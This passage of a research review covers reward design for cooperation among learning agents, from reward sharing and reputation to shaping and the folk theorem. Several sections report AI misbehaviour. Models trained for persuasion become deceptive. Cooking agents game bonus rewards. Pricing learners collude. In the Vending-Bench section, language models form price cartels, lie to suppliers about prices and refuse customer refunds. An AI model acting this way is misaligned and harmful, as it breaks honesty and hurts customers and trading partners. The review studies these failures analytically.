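An angle represents how an agent's reward compares with the average reward of the others. It is 0° if the others earn nothing, 45° if the agent earns as much as the others do on average, and 90° if only the others earn anything. Each agent has a target angle, which is 0° for selfish agents, 45° for prosocial agents and 90° for altruists, and it loses reward in proportion to the difference between the actual angle and the target.

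The researchers trained populations of 30 agents that played in random groups of five. In uniform populations, all agents had the same target, while in mixed ones the targets varied around an average. The games were Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. An equality score of 1 means that all agents earned the same amount.

| Population | Average target | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
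|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform | 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform | 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed | 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed | 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed | 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The uniform altruists earned a lot, but the rewards were divided very unequally. Most of them worked for the others' benefit, while a few specialised in collecting the apples. When all agents put others first, they still have to settle who takes the benefit.

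The paper credits diversity for the better results of the mixed populations, but the comparison doesn't separate diversity from the average level of concern. The researchers trained no uniform population at 75°, and the targets in the mixed populations had a standard deviation of at most about 11°. At 45°, the only average that appears in both groups, the mixed populations earned slightly more in both games, but the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

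The link between preferences and behaviour is clearer. Within one mixed population in HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets more often left the last apple in a patch and kept further from other agents. In Cleanup, agents with higher targets cleaned more and started cleaning before the apples ran out.

Later, *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* used preferences about others' payoffs to create varied training partners, so that agents could learn to respond to unfamiliar ones. Other later studies measured how much concern for others a game requires for cooperation, or let agents learn what rewards to give one another.

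### How much reward do agents have to share?

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, studied agreements in which each agent keeps a share *s* of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

new reward = *s* × own reward + (1 − *s*) × average reward of the others

The game's self-interest level is the largest share of their own payoffs that agents can keep while still preferring to cooperate. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 dilemma it is 0.6. If both players keep 60% and give the rest to each other, a player facing a cooperator gets 3 by either cooperating or defecting, while a player facing a defector gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. If both give away slightly more, cooperation is strictly better in either case. This matches the earlier threshold, because a player who keeps 60% of its own payoff and receives 40% of the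 other's has a *w* of 2/3.

No such calculation is possible in a complex game, so Willis and colleagues used training to estimate the self-interest level in three environments from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent tests. They first trained agents without reward sharing, adding players one at a time, and then gradually reduced *s*. This was a demanding test because the agents had to unlearn selfish policies. The researchers took the self-interest level to be the largest *s* at which the group's total reward was not significantly below the best result.

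| Environment | Agents | Estimated self-interest level | Weight on each other agent (*w*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 7 | 0.29 to 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.4 |
| Clean Up | 7 | 0.25 to 0.29 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | None, as it was not a social dilemma | – |

The shares look low because each agent divides what it gives away among six others. In Commons Harvest, an agent that keeps 29% values another agent's apple about 40% as much as its own.

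In Commons Harvest, the group's average reward rose sharply, from 295 at *s* = 0.33 to 540 at *s* = 0.29. The Clean Up estimate is less certain. At *s* = 0.29 the group earned 4,173, compared with a best result of 4,613, and the researchers counted this as significantly worse because they used a lenient significance threshold of 0.1. With the more common threshold of 0.05, the estimate would move up to between 0.29 and 0.33. Each figure comes from only five training runs.

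In Externality Mushrooms, agents choose between mushrooms that reward only the eater and mushrooms that reward the group. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so even a selfish agent gains in the long run by eating the kind that benefits everyone. Further tests showed that this is why sharing rewards didn't help. Agents trained without the gradual introduction of other players failed to discover this long-run gain. Low group rewards can thus come from poor learning even when individual and collective interests don't conflict.

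At the lowest possible share, 1/*n* for *n* agents, everyone receives the same team reward. The agents no longer have conflicting interests, but each has trouble telling whether its own actions helped, which is called the credit assignment problem. With seven agents, the reward also depends on what the other six do, so an agent may receive a good reward after doing nothing useful. Researchers call an agent that stops contributing for this reason "lazy".

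When Willis and colleagues trained new agents in both social dilemmas, they got better results at the self-interest level than with a team reward. They suggest that an agent gets a clearer signal when it keeps more of its own reward. Under the team reward in Commons Harvest, seven agents shared all their rewards but earned less in total than one agent did alone. All seven would have earned more if six had stood in a corner while the seventh harvested, but they never learned to do this.

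### Agents that pay one another

In the 5, 3, 1, 0 dilemma, two selfish players have good reason to accept a binding agreement to share rewards, because it raises both their payoffs from 1 to 3. A designer who gives only one agent a positive *w* has no guarantee of that gain, because the partner may remain selfish.

Whether payoffs actually change hands makes a large difference. Suppose one player promises its partner 40% of its earnings, and the partner promises nothing. The partner now has a *w* of 0.4, so it cooperates even if the first player defects. The first player earns 5, keeps 3 and hands over 2, and both do better than the 1 they would get from mutual defection. If the first player had instead put a *w* of 0.4 on its partner's payoff and transferred nothing, a selfish partner would have defected and left it with 0.

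Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, let agents learn such payments for themselves. They argued that self-interested parties may refuse to train on a global reward. Each agent in their method, LIO, has an ordinary policy and a separate function that decides how much to reward others for their actions. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play with their current policies and payments.
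2. Each agent updates its policy using its own payoff plus the payments it received.
3. They play again with the updated policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its payments according to how the others' changed behaviour affected its own payoff, minus a cost for paying.

The wait in step 3 matters because a reward changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it. Yang and colleagues also tried giving ordinary learners an extra "give reward" action. This sometimes worked, but the results varied greatly between runs.

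"Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents" (LIO) illustrates the problem with a game called Escape Room. An agent earns 10 points by leaving through a door, but the door opens only while another agent pulls a lever, and an agent loses 1 point by moving to the lever. Ordinary learners never learned to cooperate. LIO agents learned to reward another agent for pulling the lever and came close to the maximum combined score of 9. In a two-player version of Cleanup, one agent learned to clean the river while the other picked the apples and rewarded it for cleaning.

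Two LIO agents also learned to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, as the researchers had proved for an idealised version of LIO. But a LIO agent paired with an ordinary learner gave the learner incentives to cooperate and then defected itself. The learner's training reward included these incentives, but its payoff in the game was the worst possible. Whether the learner was exploited or fairly compensated depends on whether the incentives have any value outside training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no safeguard against agents misusing incentives.

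*D3C* (2020), which presents a rival method, criticises LIO for needing access to every other agent's policy, payment function and return. Yang and colleagues tested a version that estimates the others' policies from their behaviour, but it still needs their rewards. *D3C* also reports that ordinary learners reached the best outcome in the simplified version of Cleanup used to test LIO, contrary to the original results. If so, success in that environment is weak evidence that either method works.

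Learned payments can also stop working when the size of the rewards changes. If every payoff grows tenfold, a payment that once outweighed the temptation to defect becomes too small. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called DRIVE to avoid this. An agent that does at least as well as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reward it received from the agent, and both agents adjust their rewards by the difference.

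Suppose one player repeatedly defects against a cooperator in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game. The defector announces 5, and the cooperator, whose average is 0, replies with −5. The defector's reward falls to 0 and the cooperator's rises to 5. Swapping the payoffs this way makes cooperation dominant, and it stays dominant if every payoff is multiplied by ten. The payoffs swap fully only when the cooperator's average has fallen to 0. After a long period of mutual cooperation, that average is still about 3, so a first defection earns about 3, which is no better than cooperating.

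Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in four games with up to 12 agents while rewards rose, shrank, jumped or fluctuated during training. DRIVE kept its level of cooperation, apart from brief drops when rewards came close to zero. LIO remained stable in one game and deteriorated in the others.

The comparison is less informative about inequity aversion, which failed in the prisoner's dilemma even when the rewards were unchanged. The researchers used a guilt setting of 0.05, as Hughes and colleagues had in their apple games. With this dilemma's payoffs, guilt removes the temptation to defect only when the setting is above 1/3, so the failure was predictable.

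DRIVE also relies on honest reports. Altmann and colleagues note that a defector may avoid its penalty for a while by not announcing its rewards, and that an agent could send false replies to penalise others unfairly. Agents owned by competing companies would have a reason to mislead each other in these ways.

### Reputation in the reward

In large populations, agents may rarely meet the same partner twice, so judgements by third parties can take the place of direct payments. Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed 400 agents on a grid, where each played a social dilemma with its four neighbours. The agents also learned to rate one another. The method, LR2, multiplies an agent's payoff by a factor that depends on its reputation *P*, between 0 and 1:

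reward = payoff × (*β* + (1 − *β*) × *P*)

Here *β* is the share of the payoff that reputation can't affect. With *β* = 0.5, an agent that earns 1.3 by defecting and has a reputation of 0.1 receives a reward of about 0.72, while a cooperator that earns 1 and has a reputation of 0.9 receives 0.95.

The researchers tested whether reputation had to affect the reward by comparing LR2 with agents that could see reputations but trained on their ordinary payoffs. In both versions of the prisoner's dilemma below, mutual cooperation gives each agent 1 and mutual defection gives each agent 0.

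| Lone defector / lone cooperator | No reputation | Reputation as information only | Reputation in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 / −0.1 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 1.3 / −0.3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |

The figures are the share of cooperative actions after training. Information alone was almost enough for cooperation when the temptation to defect was small, but it didn't help when the temptation was larger.

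Reputation reduces the reward for exploiting others but doesn't remove the risk of being exploited. An agent surrounded by defectors still loses by cooperating, however good its reputation. This fits the pattern Ren and colleagues observed, in which cooperation first declined, survived in clusters of cooperating neighbours, and then spread.

In *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chiva Gil (2026) argues for using reputation only as public information, because this doesn't require control over anyone's reward. In the experiments, 500 Q-learners played single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with random partners. A central system rated them using a fixed rule, and each agent could see its own rating and its partner's.

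Cooperation emerged under two of the five rating rules tested, "stern judging" and "simple standing". Stern judging gives a good rating for cooperating with a well-rated partner or defecting against a badly rated one, and a bad rating otherwise. Simple standing gives a bad rating only for defecting against a well-rated partner. Under both rules, agents can punish defectors without damaging their own reputation. Under the other three, including one that simply rated cooperators as good and defectors as bad, the population ended up defecting.

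Information alone therefore doesn't always fail, as it did in Ren and colleagues' harder dilemma. Their agents had to learn how to rate others while also learning how to play, whereas Chiva Gil's had a reliable rule for rating others from the start. The drawback of that rule is that all the agents have to accept one central judge.

### Moral rewards for language models

Describing moral considerations to a language model in a prompt often isn't enough to make it act on them. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) placed models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games with an explicit moral context. The models often failed to act morally, particularly when doing so lowered their payoffs.

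Tennant and colleagues instead explored fine-tuning language models towards cooperative moral behaviour. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) builds on their work with a different method. It uses formulas from economics to work out what a selfish agent and a moral agent would do in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, then fine-tunes GPT-4o on examples of these choices. Both types of agent have the same beliefs about their partner, so any difference in their choices comes from their preferences. The model learns to imitate the choices that a given reward would favour, without ever receiving a reward for playing.

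The moral agent follows a model called *homo moralis*, which gives a weight *κ* (kappa) to the payoff the agent would receive if everyone acted as it does, and 1 − *κ* to its actual payoff. The model doesn't count the partner's payoff. When both players in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game move at once, cooperating against a cooperator is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5(1 − *κ*) + *κ*, or 5 − 4*κ*. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 3*κ* and defecting is worth 1.

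Cooperation is therefore dominant when *κ* is above 1/2, and the game is again chicken when *κ* is between 1/3 and 1/2. This kind of morality doesn't protect an agent from exploitation either, because when *κ* is above 1/3 the agent cooperates even with a partner it knows will defect.

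## When the reward does not say what its designer meant

A reward can make cooperation worthwhile and still produce behaviour that nobody wanted, because it's hard to express a goal as a number. Such a mismatch is a specification problem. With several agents, it takes four main forms:

- The reward leaves out a cost.
- The reward pays for a sign of success instead of success itself.
- The reward is right, but the agents settle in a bad equilibrium.
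- The agents do cooperate, but at the expense of someone outside the game.

### Costs that the reward leaves out

Suppose two armies are fighting over a strip of land, and each commander is an agent that earns one point per square kilometre gained. An army that attacks while the other holds its position takes 2 square kilometres. If both attack, the front line doesn't move. Attacking is therefore worth 2 points more than holding, whatever the other side does. The game is zero-sum, because land only changes hands.

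Now suppose the designer thinks an attacker's casualties are as bad as losing 3 square kilometres. With that cost in the reward, attacking is worth 1 point less than holding, so both armies stay where they are. By leaving out the casualties, the designer would turn a game with a peaceful solution into a pure contest. (The Pong agents that stopped serving had a reward with a similar gap, since it gave them nothing for playing.)

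The models that El and Zou trained to win over audiences in *Moloch's Bargain* became less honest as they got better at simulated sales, elections and social media:

| Goal of training | Improvement | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Votes | 4.9% gain in vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Attention | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

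A reward based on sales counts a purchase the same whether the buyer knew the truth or believed a lie. If lies increase sales, training will make them more common. The percentages are relative increases, so they don't show how common the lies became. An increase of 188.6% could take disinformation from 1% of posts to about 3%, or from 20% to 58%.

### Paying for signs of success

Agents have trouble learning from a reward for a distant goal because they rarely reach it early in training. Designers often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. These rewards are useful only if pursuing them leads the agent to the goal.

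Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, studied a layout of the cooking game Overcooked in which a counter separates two chefs. One passes onions and dishes across, and the other cooks. A delivered soup earns 20 points if it contains three onions and no points otherwise, but the cook can start cooking with a single onion. Agents trained on the delivery reward alone never learned to deliver a three-onion soup.

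The game's standard shaping rewards give agents 3 points for putting an onion in the pot, 3 for fetching a dish when one is needed, and 5 for picking up a cooked soup, whether or not the soup is valid. Agents trained with these bonuses delivered 407 soups in 150 test games, all worthless, and 386 of them contained only one onion.

The cook's rewards help explain this. A one-onion soup earns the cook 3 + 5 = 8 points. A three-onion soup earns 9 + 5 points in bonuses, plus 10 as the cook's half of the delivery reward, for a total of 24, or 8 per onion. The cook therefore gained nothing per onion by waiting for two more, and one-onion soups took less coordination.

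The bonus for bad soups was only part of the problem. Under the original arrangement, the supplier also earned nothing when its onions reached the pot. When the researchers kept the same bonuses but split them equally between the chefs, the average delivery score rose from 0.4 to 65.6, or more than three valid soups per game, though the chefs still delivered 1.2 invalid soups per game.

In a further test, Urgun and Gungor changed an improved reward so that all the credit for placing an onion went to the chef who placed it. The pair's total reward for any given behaviour stayed the same, but useful onion placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per game and the score fell to 0.4. A reward can therefore give the right total for the right events and still fail because it goes to the wrong agent.

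### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Su, Sun and Yu (2026), in *The End of Reward Engineering*, give the hypothetical example of warehouse robots that collect points by picking up and dropping the same screw again and again. A method called potential-based shaping prevents such loops. The designer gives every state a number, its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. At each step, the agent then receives an extra

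*γ* × potential of the next state − potential of the current state

where *γ* is the discount factor. Suppose holding the screw has a potential of 5, empty hands have a potential of 0, and *γ* is 0.9. Picking up the screw pays 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. Dropping it pays 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5, which counts as −4.5 because it comes one step later. The robot gains nothing from the loop, whereas a plain bonus of 5 per pickup would pay out every time.

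The same cancellation happens over a whole run. Each intermediate state's potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the potentials of the first and last states remain. If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, only the starting state's potential is left, and the agent can't change where it starts. The shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return, so the best policy remains the best.

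Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this for single agents in 1999. As Garrido-Merchán recounts, they also proved that no other kind of added reward can guarantee it in every environment. In 2011, Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the result to several agents, showing that the shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged even if each agent has its own potential.

This limits what shaping can do in a social dilemma. Suppose a designer tries to encourage cooperation in the repeated 5, 3, 1, 0 game by giving the state after mutual cooperation a potential of 10 and all other states a potential of 0. Starting from a state with a potential of 0, an agent facing a cooperator receives 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. But if it cooperates, it starts the next round in the state with a potential of 10, and the formula subtracts those 10 points whatever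 it does next. After discounting, that is a loss of 9, which brings the value of cooperating back to 3.

So this kind of shaping can't make cooperation an equilibrium in a game where it wasn't one already, such as the single-round dilemma. But it can affect which equilibrium the agents learn, as Devlin and Kudenko pointed out, and the repeated dilemma can have more than one. In the example, the 9 extra points arrive immediately and the deduction comes a round later. A learner that hasn't yet discovered the deduction may cooperate more often, and may find that its partner reciprocates.

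A reward that makes cooperation an equilibrium, such as the sum of both payoffs, changes the game. Garrido-Merchán accepts that this may be the right engineering decision but argues that researchers should report it as a change to the problem, not as a faster way to solve it. By that standard, cooperation that results from shared rewards doesn't show that self-interested agents can escape the dilemma.

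### The right reward and the wrong equilibrium

Two agents stuck hunting hares in a stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 3 and 1 need help, rather than a different reward, to reach the better equilibrium where both hunt stag.

Two ratios from economics distinguish this case from the prisoner's dilemma. The price of anarchy is the best possible total payoff divided by the total payoff in the worst equilibrium. The price of stability is the same ratio with the best equilibrium in place of the worst.

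| Game | Best total | Best equilibrium | Worst equilibrium | Price of stability | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 8 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

When the price of stability is 1, as in the stag hunt, the best outcome is an equilibrium, and shaping, a prosocial partner or a better starting point may be enough to reach it. When the price of stability is higher, as in the single-round dilemma, no equilibrium produces the best outcome, so the designer has to change the reward or the rules.

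Garrido-Merchán recommends calculating the price of anarchy before blaming the training method. If agents fall short of the best total by exactly that ratio, they have learned the behavior their rewards encourage. A larger shortfall points to a failure of learning.

### Cooperation at the customer's expense

Sellers who keep their prices high together are cooperating, since they all earn more than if they undercut one another, but this harms their customers, who aren't players in the game.

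In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues found that simple pricing algorithms could learn to collude without being told to. Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) repeated the experiment in *Beyond Human Intervention*. Two Q-learners each sell a product that costs 1 to make. In every round, each sees the previous prices, chooses one of 15 possible prices and receives its own profit as the reward.

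With the demand formula in this experiment, competing firms would each charge about 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92. The formula gives the following profits per thousand potential customers, with the row firm's profit first:

| | Rival charges 1.92 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm charges 1.92** | 337, 337 | 118, 368 |
| **Firm charges 1.47** | 368, 118 | 223, 223 |

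This is a prisoner's dilemma. If both firms charge the low price, 94% of potential customers buy something, compared with only 73% if both charge the high price.

The learners settled on prices above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single round, the other cut its price too, and both gradually returned to the high price. Earlier studies interpreted this as punishment of a defector, which would mean the learners had a real strategy for sustaining collusion.

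Further tests by Grondin and colleagues cast doubt on that. When they forced one learner to *raise* its price, the other again lowered its own, although it could have gained customers by doing nothing. When they held one learner's price just above the competitive level, the other didn't lower its price enough and lost most of its customers. The learners may simply have learned to return to a familiar price after any disturbance.

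The high prices also depended on the two learners having the same settings. If one stopped exploring earlier, the other kept learning and took advantage of its fixed behaviour. Competing companies are unlikely to choose identical settings by chance, and agreeing to do so could break existing competition law.

A more flexible learner, which used a neural network and remembered the last ten rounds, reached collusive prices very quickly against a rival with a fixed pricing policy. Its reward in this test also counted the rival's results, as a positive *w* does. In the table above, a *w* above about 0.72 makes the high price the better choice whatever the rival charges. A designer who wants low prices should therefore avoid rewards that count the rival's results, even though such rewards help other agents cooperate.

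### Language models that run vending machines

Language models can also agree on prices in plain words. *Vending-Bench 2*, a test from the AI safety company Andon Labs, has a model run a simulated vending machine business for a year and scores it on its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email one another.

Claude Opus 4.8 formed price cartels less than earlier Claude models did, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports on five Arena games between Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Early in one game, Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal, but it later considered presenting it as "market stabilization". Despite colluding, Fable 5 finished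 behind both other models.

In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to collude, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, and after adjusting for that volume, it still wrote about coordination more than twice as often.

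Another Arena round, in summer 2026, included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes, Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it lowered its own price to $2.14.

A cartel is a social dilemma for its members. Suppose customers buy 300 bottles a day and always choose the cheapest machine, or spread out evenly if prices are equal. A seller that keeps the agreement sells 100 bottles at a profit of $0.65 each and earns $65, while one that undercuts the others by a cent sells all 300 at a profit of $0.64 each and earns $192. But the defection benefits customers, especially if it starts a price war, so a measure that counts every broken agreement as a failure of cooperation would rate a good outcome for them as a bad one.

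By September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) had found no collusion between the three models in four Arena games. Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games, but its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Both models had the same goal, so the goal alone doesn't determine whether a model colludes.

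All three models still deceived their suppliers. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told another supplier it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked for and not received. The new supplier matched it. Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 also refused refunds to customers. The score omits this harm to customers as well, because it is based on the bank balance and counts a refund only as a loss.

It is uncertain how far such results apply to real businesses. Fable 5, for example, reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. A model that would treat real customers better might still behave badly in this test.

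### Testing a reward for bad incentives

One possible remedy is to check what a reward encourages before relying on it. Urgun and Gungor built a set of measurements for each of their games. For Overcooked, the program replays recorded moments and compares an agent's reward for taking an action with its reward for standing still. The comparison immediately exposed the 5-point bonus for picking up a worthless soup. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, then used the measurements to rewrite the reward and tested its changes in training.

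The model first added penalties for invalid soups, and the chefs stopped making them but didn't make any valid ones either. The score rose from 0 to 110.7 after the model added shared credit for placing onions and a small penalty for holding a dish too early. Further changes raised it to 128.7.

The researchers then trained new agents with the finished reward and compared them with agents trained in other ways. One alternative followed Eureka, an earlier method in which a language model writes a reward and revises it based on training statistics.

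| Source of the reward | Average score | With twice the training |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers, with bonuses shared equally | 65.6 | – |
| Language model, Eureka method | 65.1 | 163.1 |
| Language model with tools but no incentive measurements | 37.3 | 101.9 |
| Language model with tools and incentive measurements | 87.2 | 168.0 |

The measurements helped, but the evidence for a large advantage is weak. Each average comes from five training runs, and the 95% interval for the lead over the researchers' own reward is −8.8 to 50.3. With twice the training, the lead over the Eureka method almost disappeared. In a second Overcooked layout, the language model did nearly as well without the measurements (372.1 against 380.4), because it found the problem with invalid soups by itself.

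The approach also depends on what its designers already know. Urgun and Gungor wrote separate measurements for each game, and for Overcooked they knew in advance which soups were worthless. They chose the final reward using only the score from deliveries. A similar procedure for vending machines would select the reward that led to the highest bank balance, even if it taught agents to lie to suppliers, unless someone thought to check for lying.

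### Stating the goal in words

Su and colleagues go further and argue that handwritten numerical rewards are becoming obsolete, because people can describe what they want and language models understand the description. An instruction to "collaborate efficiently" implies many things that would be missing from a formula, such as smooth handovers and little duplicated work.

Su and colleagues' main evidence is that Eureka's rewards did better than those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robotics tasks. These were mostly tasks for single agents, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that direct evidence for groups is limited. They propose five experiments to test their ideas but haven't run them. In Urgun and Gungor's divided kitchen, the Eureka method did no better than the handwritten reward it started from, although it did much better in the other layout.

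In many of these systems, agents still maximise a numerical reward, which the language model writes from the description. Su and colleagues note that this reward may look plausible but be wrong, and that "agents should cooperate" could mean sharing resources, staying out of one another's way or actively helping.

A second option is to give language models the goal in words, as Vending-Bench does. Its goal of making as much money as possible is clear, but it leaves out suppliers and customers just as a numerical reward would. A fuller description might help, but El and Zou's models became more deceptive even when explicitly told to stay truthful. Stating a goal in words can help people notice what is missing, but they still have to add it, and training may influence the model more than the words do.

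### Reward design as mechanism design

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts with the behaviour a designer wants and works out rules that produce it. Garrido-Merchán argues that reward design is the same problem. The designer commits to a reward, and the agents do whatever earns the most under it. On this view, agents that exploit a badly written reward are working normally.

When a reward omits the harm an agent does to others, a standard solution is to subtract that harm from the agent's reward. In the 5, 3, 1, 0 dilemma, defecting takes 3 points from a cooperating partner and 4 from a defecting one. With a penalty of that size, defecting against a cooperator yields 5 − 3 = 2, compared with 3 for cooperating. Defecting against a defector yields 1 − 4 = −3, compared with 0 for cooperating, so cooperation becomes the dominant strategy. The penalty has to depend on what the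 agents do to each other, so it changes the game in a way that potential-based shaping can't.

Mechanism design can also remove the incentive to lie. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a bidder values an item at 10 and the best rival bid is 7. An honest bid of 10 wins the item for 7. A bid of 12 wins it for the same price, and a bid of 5 loses it. The bid affects whether the bidder wins but not what the winner pays, so the bidder gains nothing by lying. A designer can apply the same principle to agents that report their own abilities or confidence by making sure an agent's report doesn't determine the size of its reward.

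This guarantee covers only a bidder acting alone. A rule that gives no individual agent a reason to cheat can still reward a group for colluding. For example, if the two bidders agree beforehand that the rival will bid 1, the winner saves 6, which it can share with the rival, and the seller receives 6 less.

Mechanism design also takes the desired outcome as given, but people may disagree about it. In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options can satisfy a few reasonable conditions all at once. Garrido-Merchán points out that this applies to reinforcement learning from human feedback, where one reward model has to combine the judgements of many raters. The model's designers have to give up at least one of the conditions, and they usually don't state which.

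## Discounting and games with no known end

Penalties and shared rewards make cooperation attractive by changing what an agent gains from defecting now. A designer can also keep the payoffs the same and change how much weight the agent gives to future rewards.

The discount factor, written *γ* (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1. A reward is multiplied by *γ* once for each step it lies in the future. If *γ* is 0.9, a reward of 3 is worth 3 now, 2.7 in the next round and 2.43 in the round after that. A reward of 3 in every round, forever, has a total discounted value of 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30.

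A game that might stop after any round gives the same expected payoffs as discounting. If there is always a 0.9 chance of another round, the players reach the second round with probability 0.9 and the third with probability 0.81, so a payoff of 3 in each of those rounds is again worth 2.7 and 2.43. Laboratory experiments use this method because participants can't play forever. Schaefer (2023) explains in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that experimenters represent a discount factor of 0.75 by ending the game with probability 0.25 after each round. With a discount factor of *γ*, the game lasts 1/(1 − *γ*) rounds on average, which is 4 rounds at 0.75 and 10 at 0.9.

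When a game has a constant chance of continuing after each round, the expected number of rounds left stays the same. If that chance is 0.9, players can expect ten more rounds, counting the current one, whether they have played one round or fifty. They never know that a round is the last, so defection always carries some risk of retaliation.

### How much patience cooperation needs

The grim strategy makes the harshest simple threat, which is permanent defection. Suppose both players use this strategy in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game. A player who keeps cooperating earns 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − *γ*) in total. A player who defects earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + *γ*/(1 − *γ*). Cooperating is at least as good when

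3/(1 − *γ*) ≥ 5 + *γ*/(1 − *γ*)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *γ* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*γ*, so *γ* must be at least 0.5. For any prisoner's dilemma, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P). The numerator is the immediate gain from defecting, and the denominator is that gain plus the loss in each later round.

Garrido-Merchán works out the values on either side of the threshold. At *γ* = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting 5.67. At 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5.

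Milder threats require more patience. Tit-for-tat punishes a defection for only one round if the defector then goes back to cooperating, so a player can alternate between defecting and cooperating and earn 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. At *γ* = 0.6 this is worth 7.81, more than the 7.5 from steady cooperation. Alternating stops being profitable only when *γ* reaches 2/3. (Even then, tit-for-tat fails Usui and Ueda's stricter test.)

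### How the reward changes the threshold

If each agent's reward counts the other player's payoff with weight *w*, the same calculation with rewards of 3 + 3*w*, 5 and 1 + *w* gives a threshold of

(2 − 3*w*)/(4 − *w*)

| *w* | Gain from defecting once | Loss in each later round | Lowest *γ* that sustains cooperation | Average number of rounds at that *γ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
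| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| −1/2 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.78 | 4.5 |
| −1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | No finite number |

Rivalry raises the threshold because it increases the gain from defecting and weakens the punishment. At *w* = −0.9, cooperation needs a discount factor of at least 0.96, which corresponds to a game that lasts about 25 rounds on average. At *w* = −1, the threat of punishment doesn't deter defection at all, so no discount factor is high enough. If the two agents have different weights, each has its own threshold, and the discount factor must meet the higher one, which belongs to the more rivalrous agent.

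The formula holds only up to *w* = 1/4, where the dilemma turns into chicken. Concern for the partner reduces the temptation to defect, but beyond this point mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, so neither agent can credibly threaten it as the usual punishment.

For *w* up to 2/3, the players can use another punishment, because chicken has an equilibrium in which only one player cooperates. They can agree that anyone who breaks a deal to cooperate must be the lone cooperator from then on. At *w* = 0.5, this reduces the offender's payoff from 4.5 to 2.5 per round, while a single defection gains only 0.5, so a discount factor of 0.2 is enough to sustain cooperation.

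### The folk theorem

Cooperation is only one of many outcomes that threats can sustain. Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem, because it was common knowledge among them in the 1950s before anyone had published it. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a well-known version in 1986. They showed that if two players are patient enough, some equilibrium produces any given pair of average payoffs, as long as the players can reach that pair through some mixture of outcomes and each gets more than the other could force them down to. The threats in this equilibrium are credible, meaning that carrying them out is in the players' own interest.

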